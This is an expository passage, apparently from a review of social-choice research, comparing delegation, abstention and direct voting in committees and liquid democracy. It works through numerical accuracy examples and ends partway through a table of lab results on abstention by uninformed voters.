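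In Proposition 6, Dhillon and colleagues conclude that voting in the same kind of committee without delegation is not dominance solvable. They assume at least one perfectly informed expert, at least as many truth-seeking members as the partisans' lead, and the third condition above. Their proof also uses the minimum number of nonexperts from Proposition 5, and the conclusion can fail without that minimum. For example, in a committee of one expert and one nonexpert, abstaining is always best for the nonexpert, so direct voting is dominance solvable too.

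The proposition also describes the equilibria that remain under direct voting. In some efficient ones, just enough nonexperts vote against the larger partisan camp to cancel its lead, and the rest abstain. If there are more nonexperts than this requires, several such equilibria exist, because different nonexperts can be the ones who vote. If the number of experts exceeds the larger camp's lead, there is also a simpler efficient equilibrium in which all the nonexperts abstain.

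Dhillon and colleagues describe abstention by all the nonexperts as an inefficient equilibrium when the partisans' lead is larger than the number of experts. This is true only if it is larger by at least two votes. In the committee of nine the difference is one vote, so a nonexpert who switched from abstaining to voting for B would turn B's 3–2 defeat in state b into a tie. That committee still has an inefficient equilibrium, in which all four nonexperts vote for A.

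### How much of the result is due to delegation

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's swing voter's curse model, elections are sure to produce the full-information outcome only as the electorate grows without limit, whereas a committee of nine with delegation reaches it exactly. This comparison overstates the power of delegation, because Proposition 5 also assumes that everyone's type, meaning their aims and information, is known, while Feddersen and Pesendorfer treat types as private.

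Direct voting with known types shows the effect of the second change alone. The committee of nine has efficient equilibria without delegation, and in those equilibria it also always decides correctly. So a perfect decision at a fixed size does not require delegation, but delegation helps the members settle on that decision because the alternatives do not survive the second round of deletion.

A committee could get the same help without delegation if a chair named two nonexperts to vote for B and two to abstain. None of the four would have a reason to disobey, but the chair would have to know the partisans' lead and reassign the roles whenever it changed. With delegation, each nonexpert only needs to recognise one truth-seeking expert.

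Members can reach the efficient outcome without agreeing on roles even when they can delegate only to people on a fixed list. Dhillon and colleagues also consider the nine voters under this system, representative democracy. If the list consists of the expert and one partisan of each option, the nonexperts all give their votes to the expert, and the game is again dominance solvable. If the list includes a nonexpert instead of the expert, the expert can still support the correct option through a partisan representative, but the nonexperts must again divide themselves between voting for B and abstaining.

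### When the expert can be wrong

The assumption that someone knows the state with certainty is strong, but Dhillon and colleagues point out that it is enough for the expert's optimal weight, log(q/(1 − q)), to exceed the sum of the optimal weights of all the other truth-seeking members. With even prior odds, no combination of their signals can then outweigh the expert's. The expert should always vote sincerely, and a nonexpert never does harm by delegating to the expert.

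If partisans also receive informative signals, deleting dominated strategies takes three rounds. Until the partisans' dominated strategies are deleted in the first round, the expert has to consider that partisans might be voting on their signals. Once the partisans' votes are fixed, the expert's other strategies become dominated in the second round, and the nonexperts' other strategies become dominated in the third.

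The table shows how many other truth-seeking members an expert can outweigh if they all have the same precision.

| Expert's precision | Others at 0.55 | Others at 0.6 | Others at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 11 | 5 |

An expert of precision 0.95 can therefore outweigh at most seven others of precision 0.6. To outweigh 20 of them, the expert would need a precision of about 0.9997. Condorcet's limit result applies to large groups, but in a large enough group an expert cannot outweigh all the others unless the expert is infallible or the others know nothing.

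The condition can also fail if the committee has a second good expert. If two members both have precision 0.95, neither outweighs the other, so neither can outweigh the rest of the committee combined. Two perfectly informed experts do not cause this problem because they always agree.

When the condition holds, the efficient decision is the expert's, and the other members' evidence adds nothing. Delegation prevents the committee from doing worse than the expert would alone, which happens when an expert of precision 0.95 and six nonexperts all vote sincerely and the majority is right only 80.7% of the time.

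When the condition fails, the argument that everyone should delegate no longer holds. For example, four nonexperts of precision 0.6 together outweigh an expert of precision 0.8. Whether a nonexpert should delegate can then depend on what the others do, and in some committees too many members may delegate.

### Talking before the vote

Members who know one another and all want the right answer could announce their signals and then vote for the option that the combined evidence favours. This can work better than delegation. With one expert of precision 0.8 and four nonexperts of precision 0.6, honest discussion would let the committee reach the full 80.5%, while the best equilibrium with delegation reaches 80.27%. Members could also use a discussion just to agree on who votes and who abstains.

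In the jury model of *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006), jurors can talk before they vote, and every voting rule that does not require unanimity then has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. The jurors announce what they know, the announcements determine a verdict, and everyone votes for it. No single vote can change the result, so no juror gains by voting differently. One round of public announcements is enough. However, *Deliberation and Voting Rules* notes that Gerardi and Yariv's theorem does not guarantee that the jurors reveal all their private information.

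Gerardi and Yariv also prove a version of this result that excludes dominated strategies, but it does not cover the committees in Proposition 5 because it assumes that the other jurors' information could persuade any juror of either verdict. This rules out partisans and any expert whose own signal settles the question. They illustrate the problem with 12 jurors who have no private information, nine of whom prefer acquittal and three conviction. However long they talk, the jurors convict if the rule requires three votes or fewer for conviction and acquit if it requires more.

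Dhillon and colleagues give two reasons why talk might not replace delegation. The first is that partisans can distort the talk. Suppose members submit reports and the committee sees only the totals. If more reports of one kind make state a seem more likely, partisans of A will submit that kind regardless of what they have seen, which makes the totals less informative.

This is a minor difficulty for the nine voters, who know which members are partisans. If the expert announces the state and the four nonexperts vote accordingly, the correct option wins 8–1 or 6–3, as with delegation. The objection is stronger when reports are anonymous or members' preferences are private. However, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) argue that committee members will share all their information only if they are uncertain about one another's preferences.

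The second reason is that the effect of a message depends on how listeners interpret it. A vote for A counts towards A whatever the other members think, but an announcement about the state helps only if they believe it. If the nonexperts ignore the expert's announcements, the expert has no reason to make them accurate, and if the announcements carry no information, the nonexperts are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Dhillon and colleagues note that when members can talk before voting, such an equilibrium always exists, and deleting dominated strategies never singles out the efficient outcome, because no message is best regardless of how others interpret it.

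Experiments suggest that people seldom babble. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with common or conflicting interests. Discussion made results more similar across the three rules and improved efficiency throughout. Saral (2022) cautions that this finding concerns costless communication, whereas most real communication is costly.

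Talk is also more promising for committees than for large electorates. *Deliberation and Voting* (Odora, 2025) studies voters who agree on the correct candidate in some states of the world and disagree in others. With such voters, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule when the electorate is large enough.

Members may give the expert too little weight even when they talk honestly. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment in which members had different, publicly known biases. About 80% of them told the truth and voted with the majority of the announced signals, while the rest lied strategically. Following the majority gives every signal equal weight. If the members with precisions 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 did this, they would be right 79.2% of the time, the same as if they had voted sincerely without talking.

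## Delegation when competence and aims are private

So far, the committees that gained from delegation had members who knew who was well informed and who was partisan. Theorem 1 of Dhillon and colleagues shows that the option to delegate cannot lower the best outcome even when members don't know these things, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proves that delegation always brings some gain if members can identify the experts, even if they know little about everyone else. The paper revises the 2022 working paper by Campbell, Casella and colleagues.

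### Known experts, unknown nonexperts

In this model, everyone seeks the truth, the prior odds are even, and the committee has at least one expert and at least two nonexperts. Everyone knows who the experts are and that each has precision p. Each nonexpert's precision is an independent random draw between 0.5 and p, known only to that nonexpert. Members can vote or delegate but cannot abstain, and each delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert.

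The theorem states that, in a committee of any finite size, some equilibrium with delegation is correct strictly more often than everyone voting sincerely. The proof first shows that everyone voting is not an equilibrium. Suppose a committee has an odd number of members, one of them an expert. If all the others vote, a nonexpert's choice between voting and delegating matters only when they split evenly. The expert's side then has one nonexpert fewer than the other side, so the other nonexperts' votes cancel, leaving the expert's signal against that of one average nonexpert. If their precisions are 0.7 and 0.6, the expert is right in 61% of such ties. A nonexpert with a precision close to 0.5 should therefore delegate.

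The second step uses McLennan's argument that the best profile in which all nonexperts follow the same plan is an equilibrium. Since it is not an equilibrium for everyone to vote, the best profile must be strictly better than the one in which everyone votes.

The theorem requires at least two nonexperts. With one nonexpert and two equally precise experts, the nonexpert's choice matters only when the experts disagree. In that case, delegating to one of them at random is no better than tossing a coin.

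In these equilibria, experts always vote, and each nonexpert delegates if their privately known precision is below a cutoff. The nonexperts don't have to agree on who will delegate, because each compares only their own precision with the cutoff.

### The cutoff for three voters

Suppose the expert has precision 0.7 and each of two nonexperts is equally likely to have any precision between 0.5 and 0.7. If one nonexpert delegates, the expert has a majority whatever the other does. A nonexpert's choice therefore matters only if the other nonexpert votes, and then only if both of their signals disagree with the expert's. Voting is better if the two signals together outweigh the expert's:

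q/(1 − q) × m/(1 − m) > 0.7/0.3.

Here q is the nonexpert's own precision and m is the average precision of a nonexpert who votes. If the cutoff is c, nonexperts who vote have precisions spread evenly between c and 0.7, so m = (c + 0.7)/2. A nonexpert exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between voting and delegating, which gives

c/(1 − c) × (c + 0.7)/(1.3 − c) = 7/3.

This simplifies to 4c² − 18.2c + 9.1 = 0, and the solution in the relevant range is c = 0.572. Each nonexpert therefore delegates with probability 0.36. The committee is right 71.2% of the time, compared with 69.6% if everyone votes and 70% if the expert decides alone. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which both nonexperts always delegate, so the expert decides alone.

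The guarantee depends on some nonexperts having almost worthless signals. Mooers and colleagues note that delegation brings no improvement in an odd-sized committee with one expert if two signals of the lowest possible precision together outweigh the expert's. Suppose the expert has precision 0.75 and no nonexpert is below 0.65. The expert's signal multiplies the odds by 3, while two of the weakest nonexpert signals multiply them by 1.86 × 1.86 = 3.45. A nonexpert who disagrees with the expert when the other votes are tied should therefore vote. With two nonexperts of precision 0.65, the committee is right 76.4% of the time when all three members vote and 75% when either nonexpert delegates.

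### Delegating compared with abstaining

A nonexpert with a weak signal could also abstain. Abstaining removes one vote and so increases the influence of everyone who still votes, while delegating increases only the delegate's. If the delegator's signal differs from the delegate's, delegating moves a vote from one side to the other and changes the margin by two.

Mooers and colleagues calculate the best equilibria for two committees. In each, a fifth of the members are experts with precision 0.7, and the nonexperts' precisions are again spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7.

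| | 5 members, 1 expert | 15 members, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Cutoff for delegating | 0.543 | 0.532 |
| Cutoff for abstaining | 0.580 | 0.581 |

Delegation is better in the smaller committee and abstention in the larger one, but neither adds more than two percentage points to accuracy. Nonexperts should delegate much less often than they should abstain. In the larger committee, about two of the 12 nonexperts would delegate on average, while about five would abstain.

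Delegation can lose its advantage over abstention in a committee only slightly larger than five. With one expert and eight nonexperts, accuracy is 76.8% with delegation and 77.0% with abstention. As the committee grows, the nonexperts' combined evidence becomes more valuable relative to the expert's, so concentrating votes on the expert does more harm.

Delegation can be more useful when precision is private than when all nonexperts are equally precise. Suppose the four nonexperts in the committee of five all have a known precision of 0.6, which is also the average in the example above. Dhillon and colleagues show that, if members treat the two possible signals alike, exactly one nonexpert should delegate. The expert's optimal weight is 2.09 times a nonexpert's, so the expert should have two votes. This gives an accuracy of 72.0%. When precision varies and each nonexpert knows only their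 own, accuracy reaches 73.1% because the members with the weakest signals delegate.

The gains are larger when the expert is much better than the others. If the expert's precision in the committee of five rises to 0.9, accuracy is 78.6% when everyone votes and about 90% in the best equilibrium with either delegation or abstention. Mooers and colleagues find that the two options differ by less than 0.01% in this case, so delegation adds almost nothing beyond what abstention achieves.

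Abstention lacks delegation's general guarantee because its benefit depends on whether the committee has an odd or even number of members. Suppose everyone else votes and one nonexpert has an almost worthless signal. In an even-sized committee, the nonexpert's vote can change the result only by turning a one-vote majority, which is probably right, into a tie, so abstaining is better. In an odd-sized committee, the vote matters only when it breaks a tie, and even a worthless signal does that as well as a coin toss. Everyone voting is therefore an equilibrium in odd-sized committees, and it can be the best one.

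This happens, for example, when most nonexperts are nearly as good as the expert. Suppose a committee has two nonexperts and an expert of precision 0.7, and the probability density of a nonexpert's precision rises with the square of its distance above 0.5, giving an average of 0.65. If all three vote, the committee is right 74.1% of the time. The only equilibrium with abstention leaves the decision to the expert, who is right 70% of the time. Delegation still improves on voting by everyone, as the theorem implies, but by less than 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to matter in practice.

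Mooers and colleagues calculate what happens if all the nonexperts use the same mistaken cutoff. In the committee of 15, the largest possible loss from delegating with the wrong cutoff, compared with voting by everyone, is more than six times the largest possible gain from delegating with the right one. The range of cutoffs that improve on voting by everyone is only half as wide for delegation as for abstention.

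These comparisons allow either delegation or abstention, but not both. Dhillon and colleagues allow both, so abstention's small lead in the committee of 15 is consistent with their theorem.

### Abstention in a large electorate

McMurray studies abstention in an electorate of random size, where everyone has the same aim and each person knows how precise their own information is, but not how precise anyone else's is. In a small electorate, a moderately informed person can reasonably expect to be among the best informed. In a large one, many others know more, which might seem a reason for almost everyone to abstain.

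People of moderate precision keep voting however large the electorate gets. The swing voter's curse grows stronger as the electorate grows, but only up to a point, because the difference between leading by one vote and trailing by one matters less and less. In McMurray's simple examples, turnout approaches 50 to 60%, and some people with below-average precision vote.

McMurray also proves that this level of participation is optimal. Discouraging less informed people from voting would discard useful evidence. Making everyone vote would also lose information, because the decision to vote indicates a relatively strong signal. Committee members can likewise use what they know about the strength of their own signals to choose between voting and delegating, but to delegate they also need to know something about the person who will receive their vote.

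### When the delegate might be a partisan

When partisans are equally likely to favour either option, the risk that a delegate is a partisan has the same effect as lower precision. If a member seeks the truth with probability t and would then vote correctly with probability q, his or her vote is correct with probability tq + (1 − t)/2. An expert of precision 0.9 who has an even chance of being a partisan is therefore only as reliable as a member of precision 0.7 who is known to seek the truth.

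Delegation can be valuable despite this risk. Suppose a committee of Ann, Ben and Carla must choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be correct. Ann knows which is correct, but the others think there is a 20% chance that she is a partisan, equally likely to favour A or B. Ben seeks the truth but is uninformed. Carla is a partisan, but nobody else knows which option she favours.

If Ben delegates to Ann, her choice wins, and it is correct with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If he abstains, Ann and Carla tie whenever they disagree, and accuracy falls to 70%. It is also 70% if Ben always votes for the same option.

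Allowing members to use only part of a vote would not help this committee. Bouton and colleagues (2022) study voters who each have several votes and choose how many to use. Splitting one vote between the options has the same effect, since giving 0.6 of a vote to A and 0.4 to B is equivalent to giving 0.2 to A and abstaining with the rest. If Ann seeks the truth and Carla opposes her, their full votes cancel, and the result depends on Ben, who doesn't know the state, or on a coin toss. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70% unless Ben can give his vote to Ann. Dhillon and colleagues likewise find that delegation and partial abstention have different effects, and that delegation can lead to better outcomes.

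In other committees, partial votes do better. Suppose three truth-seeking members each have an even chance of having precision 0.9 or 0.6, and each knows only their own. Members with precision 0.9 cast a full vote, and those with 0.6 cast a fifth of a vote. One strong signal then outweighs two weak ones, and a weak signal breaks a tie between two strong ones. The committee therefore always makes the decision it would make if members pooled their information, and its accuracy is 88.4%. Accuracy is 84.4% if everyone casts a full vote, and 85.9% if members with weak signals abstain.

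No pattern of whole votes, abstentions and delegations can match the 88.4%. Two votes for B would defeat a single expert who favours A, so at most one of the three members can plan to vote for B after a weak b signal. Now suppose all three signals are weak, and only that member's signal points to a. Nobody then votes for B, even though two of the three signals favour it. The member could vote for B after either signal, but that vote would ignore their own evidence. Partial votes are useful here because members know how good their own evidence is, whereas delegation helps when they know whose evidence is better.

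Two members can also have directly opposed aims. Mooers and colleagues give an example with one expert, whose aim is known, and two nonexperts. Each nonexpert is equally likely to share the expert's aim or to want the opposite result in each state. With an expert of precision 0.8 and nonexperts of precision 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which nonexperts delegate if they share the expert's aim and vote if they don't. Nonexperts then get the result they want 56.4% of the time. They do equally well on average if those who share the expert's aim abstain instead of delegating.

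When nonexperts have precision 0.7, they get the result they want 59.3% of the time in the best equilibrium with delegation. If they can abstain but not delegate, they get it 60% of the time in an equilibrium where everyone votes. Allowing delegation is therefore not always better than allowing only abstention when nonexperts' aims are hidden, even if the expert's aim is known.

### Delegating to someone unknown

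*Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) reaches a less favourable result. In its model, some people do not want to vote and either abstain or delegate. Those who delegate cannot tell the voters apart, so each delegated vote is equally likely to go to any voter. The paper mainly applies the model to conflicting preferences, but the model also covers voters who share an aim and are each independently right with the same probability, above one half.

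Their first theorem is that random delegation lowers the probability that the correct option wins. Suppose there are three voters of precision 0.6 and two delegators. If the delegators abstain, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If both delegate to the same voter, which happens with probability 1/3, that voter decides alone and is right only 60% of the time. Otherwise, two voters have two votes each and the third has one, so any two of them still form a majority and accuracy stays at 64.8%. Overall accuracy is therefore 63.2%. The paper gives the probability that one voter receives both votes as 1/9, but this is the probability that a particular voter does.

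Random delegation does not always cause a loss. With four voters and one delegator, it has the same effect as settling ties with a coin toss, as in the earlier example of four experts and one spare vote.

When the number of voters is random with an average of 20 and each has precision 0.6, accuracy is 81.4% without delegation, 79.1% with ten delegators and 80.9% with 300. Accuracy recovers with 300 because, with so many delegated votes, each voter receives a similar share. Limiting each voter to two votes raises accuracy only to 79.3% when there are ten delegators. With 300, almost everyone reaches the limit, so voters have nearly equal weight and accuracy returns to 81.4%.

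These results also require voters to choose independently. Gersbach and colleagues give an example in which B always has two supporters, while A has four with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.4. Without delegation, A wins 60% of the time. If A has four supporters, one randomly delegated vote cannot overturn its two-vote lead. If A has only one, the delegated vote goes to that supporter a third of the time and creates a tie. This raises A's overall chance of winning to 66.7%, so random delegation here helps the option that was already more likely to win.

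The crucial difference from the favourable results is what delegators know about the recipients. In Mooers and colleagues' model, delegated votes also go to random recipients, but only among publicly identified experts. Similarly, Ben's delegation helps because he knows that Ann is more reliable than Carla. Dhillon and colleagues' theorem does not require this knowledge, because members who lack it can avoid delegating. In Gersbach and colleagues' model, delegators who seek the truth and have no evidence of their own should abstain.

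Partial knowledge of who the expert is may also not be enough. Suppose a fourth member with no evidence joins the committee of one expert of precision 0.8 and two nonexperts of precision 0.6. Without this member's vote, the committee is right 74.4% of the time if the other three vote sincerely. Delegating to the expert raises accuracy to 77.2%, but delegating to a nonexpert lowers it to 67.2%. The fourth member should delegate only if the chance of picking the expert is above 72%.

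## When delegation follows fixed rules instead of strategy

The models so far assume that members consider what the others will do when deciding whether to delegate. Computer scientists who study liquid democracy usually make the simpler assumption that each voter follows a fixed rule, such as delegating to a better-informed acquaintance, whatever the others do. Such a rule can give many votes to the same person, and the group then loses the evidence held by everyone who delegated.

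### Two tests and a star

In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) place voters in a network where each person knows only some of the others. A voter's competence is the probability of voting correctly, and it can be below one half. People can delegate only to acquaintances whose competence exceeds their own by at least a fixed amount, so delegations cannot form a cycle.

A rule's gain is the probability of a correct decision with delegation minus the probability under direct voting. Kahng and colleagues propose two tests:

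- Positive gain: for some fixed γ > 0, at every sufficiently large group size, there is a network in which the rule gains at least γ.
- Do no harm: for every ε > 0, the rule never loses more than ε in any network once the group is large enough.

Kahng and colleagues accept that a rule can pass the second test and still do worse than direct voting in small groups such as committees.

The first test is easy to pass if some voters are wrong more often than right. Suppose five people have competence 0.7 and five have 0.3. Direct voting is then right half the time. If each of the weaker five delegates to a different one of the stronger five, the group is right 83.7% of the time. But delegation can barely improve accuracy in a large group whose average competence is clearly above one half.

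Kahng and colleagues use a star-shaped network to show how delegation can do harm. The voter at the centre has competence 4/5. All the others, the leaves, have competence 2/3 and know only the centre. If every leaf delegates to the centre, the centre decides alone and is right 80% of the time, whatever the group size. The table compares this with direct voting and with a limit of three votes for the centre.

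| Voters | Direct voting | All leaves delegate | Centre limited to three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 87.8% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | over 99.9% |

The loss from full delegation is zero in a committee of three, three percentage points in a committee of five, and almost 20 points among 101 voters. Delegation cannot help in any of these groups, because direct voting already matches the pooled-information decision. The centre's optimal weight is twice a leaf's, since log 4 = 2 log 2. With an even number of leaves, the extra weight could change the decision only when the evidence on the two sides balances exactly, and then both choices are equally good.

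Strategic leaves could avoid the loss. In the group of nine, accuracy stays at 87.8% after the first delegation, but falls to 85.6% after the second, 82.3% after the third and 80% after the fourth. A leaf who expects one colleague to delegate should therefore vote, but a leaf who follows the rule delegates anyway. Strategic leaves can still end up with the worse outcome, because delegation by all eight is also a Nash equilibrium.

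### Why no local rule passes both tests

Voters at the leaves might follow a more cautious rule, such as delegating only when they know several more competent voters. But Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule passes both tests. A rule is local if each voter's choice depends only on which people they know and which of those are sufficiently more competent than they are.

A rule with positive gain must sometimes delegate, so for some numbers k and m, a voter who knows m people, k of them better, delegates with a fixed positive probability. In the proof, Kahng and colleagues build a network in which many voters are in this position and all know the same k better voters. They add people who know nobody and set everyone's competence so that direct voting is almost certain to produce a correct majority, but only a narrow one. If all k better voters are wrong, the votes delegated to them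 are enough to reverse the result.

When the better voters have competence p, the loss approaches (1 − p)^k, which does not shrink as the group grows. With p = 0.8, this limit is 20 percentage points for one central voter but only 0.8 points for three. Even the smaller loss fails the second test, which requires the loss to vanish. Knowing which acquaintance is the most competent would not help, because the k better voters are all equally competent.

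This result depends on choosing the worst network for each rule. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) show in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* that local rules can pass both tests in networks that are not dominated by a few people. These include networks in which everyone knows everyone, networks in which each person knows a fixed number of randomly chosen others, and, under further conditions, networks in which nobody has too many acquaintances. In the first two, voters delegate to a randomly chosen acquaintance who is more competent than they are, but only if they have enough such acquaintances.

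### What a cap changes

Capping the number of votes one person can hold directly limits concentration. In a very large star, the centre's mistakes decide the outcome only if the centre holds more than a quarter of the votes. When it holds exactly a quarter, the leaves who still vote hold the other three quarters, and the two thirds of them who are right cast half of all votes. Any cap below a quarter therefore makes the decision almost always correct.

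A cap that works in every network must be much stricter, because the correct side may win a direct vote by only a narrow margin. Kahng and colleagues' Greedy Cap procedure repeatedly finds the person to whom the most remaining voters could delegate, gives that person votes up to the cap and removes everyone involved. It passes both tests if all competences stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1 and the cap grows without limit but more slowly than √(log n), which is only 3.7 for a million voters and 4.6 for a billion. Because the condition concerns growth, it can't be used to choose a cap for a committee of nine.

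The procedure requires someone to see the whole network and assign the delegations, so it is not local. In the proof, if many voters delegate, average competence rises enough to outweigh the added effect of chance, and if only a few do, the result barely changes. Both arguments rely on the group being large.

Kahng and colleagues also show why competences of 0 and 1 are a problem. In the smallest version of their example, one member is always right, and the other two have competences 2/3 and 1/3. Direct voting succeeds if at least one of these two is right, which has probability 7/9. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the stronger holds two of the three votes, and the group is right with probability only 2/3. Capping each member at two votes would not prevent this loss of 1/9.

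Excluding perfect voters removes the problem in large groups but not in committees. In a committee of three whose members are right with probability 0.99, 0.8 and 0.6, direct voting is right 91.6% of the time. If the 0.6 member knows only the 0.8 member and delegates to them, accuracy falls to 80%, because the 0.8 member then holds two of the three votes.

A gentler alternative is to reduce a vote's weight each time someone passes it on. In an example from *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024), one voter of competence 0.9 holds a majority of the votes, so the group is right 90% of the time. If each transfer multiplies a vote's weight by less than about 0.85, the other two active voters, each of competence 0.8, can together outvote this person, and accuracy rises to 92.8%. If their competence were 0.6, the same change would lower accuracy to 79.2%. Limiting one voter's weight helps only if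 that voter would otherwise have more weight than their competence justifies.

### When chance spreads the votes

In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) reply that Kahng and colleagues' negative result relies on worst cases. In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone, and chance determines each person's competence, whether they delegate and to whom. The delegation probabilities can depend on competence, but voters do not reason about what others will do. Berinsky and colleagues therefore require only that a rule pass each test with probability approaching 1 as the group grows.

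They prove that delegation does no harm, in this sense, under two conditions. The largest number of votes held by one person must become a vanishing share of the total, and delegation must raise the average competence behind the votes by at least a fixed amount. Three patterns of behaviour meet these conditions and also pass the positive-gain test, for any continuous distribution of competence:

- Everyone delegates with the same probability, below 1, to a randomly chosen person who is more competent.
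- People are less likely to delegate the more competent they are, and those who delegate choose anyone at random.
- Everyone delegates with the same probability, below 1, and is more likely to choose a more competent person, though less competent people also receive some votes.

Delegating to random people can help in the second pattern because the people who still vote are more competent than average. Suppose competence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, and the probability of delegating falls steadily from 1 at the bottom to 0 at the top. Average competence is then 0.6 in the whole group but 0.633 among those who vote. In Gersbach and colleagues' model, random delegation did harm because voters were no more competent than the people delegating to them.

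In the second and third patterns, the largest number of votes held by one person grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size. Votes are more concentrated in the first pattern, because weaker voters' delegations pass up through better ones. If each person in the first pattern delegates with probability one half, Berinsky and colleagues' formulas give the most competent voter an average of 3.3 votes out of nine (37%), 11 out of 101 (11%) and about 1,100 out of a million (0.1%).

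### Why these guarantees need large numbers

When person i holds wᵢ votes and has competence pᵢ, the variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of wᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If nobody holds more than w of the n votes, this variance is at most nw/4, so the standard deviation is at most ½√(nw). If the average competence, weighted by votes held, is 0.6, the expected number of correct votes exceeds n/2 by n/10. The bound on the standard deviation guarantees that this surplus is at least two standard deviations only if w is at most 1% of n. A committee of nine cannot meet this condition, because each member holds 11% of the votes even before anyone delegates.

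Chatterjee and colleagues give another condition for avoiding harm, which also depends on group size. Competences must stay away from 0 and 1, and the number of people who delegate must grow more slowly than √n. Among a million voters of competence 0.6, chance typically moves the number of correct votes by about 490, while 100 delegations can change it by at most 100. Among nine such voters, chance typically moves the number by about 1.5, and two delegations can change it by two.

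A rule that passes both tests in a large group can therefore harm a committee. Three people who follow the second pattern with the probabilities in the example are right 62.4% of the time if votes caught in a cycle count as abstentions, compared with 64.8% under direct voting. Delegation makes the average voter more accurate, but in a group of three, a single delegation lets one person decide alone. A strategic committee could avoid this by voting directly.

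### When circumstances change after people delegate

Delegating to the person who is better on average can also go wrong if new information arrives before the vote. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a public announcement, such as an audit report, that affects voters differently. One voter is always right after one kind of announcement but right only 40% of the time after the other. Everyone else is right 60% of the time in both cases. The two kinds are equally likely, so the first voter is right 70% of the time on average, and everyone else delegates to them.

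The group is then right 70% of the time at any size, while direct voting becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The difference is much smaller in small groups, where direct voting is right 69.6% of the time with three voters, 71.7% with five and 75.7% with nine.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest delegating only to someone who is clearly better after either announcement. This rule would prevent the delegations in the example, but it does not by itself prevent votes from becoming concentrated. Gilbert and colleagues stress that better delegates are not enough if a few of them hold too many votes.

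### Voters who care about their own accuracy

*On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2019) models voters who each want their own vote to be accurate, whether they cast it or someone else does, rather than wanting the group to decide correctly. Voting directly may take effort. An equilibrium always exists if voting directly takes no effort, or if it is fixed and known which voters want the same option.

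In one simulation, 250 voters want the same option and have an average competence, or probability of voting correctly, of about 0.75. When voting takes no effort and people revise their choices in turn, they all end up delegating to the most competent voter, who is right about 89% of the time. This makes each person's vote more accurate but the group's decision less accurate, because direct voting by all 250 would almost always be right. The same behaviour would make a committee of nine less accurate too, since its best member would be right about 82% of the time on average, compared with 95% for direct voting.

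When voting well takes effort, delegation can make the group less accurate. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a group in which one member votes without effort but is barely better than a coin toss, while the others would always be right if they made a considerable effort. If that effort lowers each one's payoff by 0.49 and the first member's competence is 0.52, voting directly is worth 0.51 and delegating to the first member is worth 0.52. They all delegate, and the group is right 52% of the time. In simulations where voters choose once and simultaneously, even a small penalty for effort leaves up to half of them in delegation cycles.

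Delegation is safer if voters act in sequence and delegate only when doing so makes the group's decision more accurate. According to Dhillon and colleagues, Armstrong and Larson (2021) proved that, among voters who share an aim and know one another's competence, this process always reaches an equilibrium at least as accurate as direct voting. In the star with nine voters, nobody would delegate, since the first delegation would not improve accuracy. With one expert of precision 0.8 and four nonexperts of precision 0.6, the first delegation to the expert raises accuracy from 75.2% to 79.2%, the second raises it to 80%, and further delegations have no effect.

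This guarantee holds for groups of any size, but unlike a local rule, it requires each voter to know how a delegation would affect the whole group. The gain may also be small. Armstrong and Larson tested delegation among machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Even the best possible delegations did not significantly improve accuracy in small electorates, and neither did quickly computable rules in electorates of realistic size.

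According to *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* (2024), even approximating the best delegations is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large group. But for a committee of nine, a computer can check all of the roughly 387 million patterns in which each member either votes sincerely or delegates, if the members' precisions are known.

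## How people delegate in experiments

People often abstain on questions they know little about, even when voting would take no extra effort. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, cite Illinois in 1994, where almost a million people voted for governor but skipped a constitutional amendment on the same ballot. They also cite David Lassen's study of a referendum in Copenhagen. Residents of four of the city's fifteen districts received detailed information before the vote, and those with more information were more likely to vote.

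Both cases fit the swing voter's curse, but also a simpler explanation, that people vote when they feel sure of their choice, without considering when their vote matters. Battaglini and colleagues designed a laboratory experiment in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

### Abstention by uninformed voters

The participants were 56 Princeton students in groups of seven, which changed every round. Each group had to identify which of two jars, A or B, the experimenters had picked. Each member had a one-in-four chance of learning the answer and otherwise learned nothing. Members could vote for A or B, or abstain. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and five cents if it was wrong. In some rounds a computer played the partisans by adding two or four votes for A, regardless of which jar was correct.

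Informed members voted for the correct jar every time. The table shows what the uninformed members did.

| Chance that A is correct | Computer votes for A | Predicted votes for B | Votes for B | Votes for A | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
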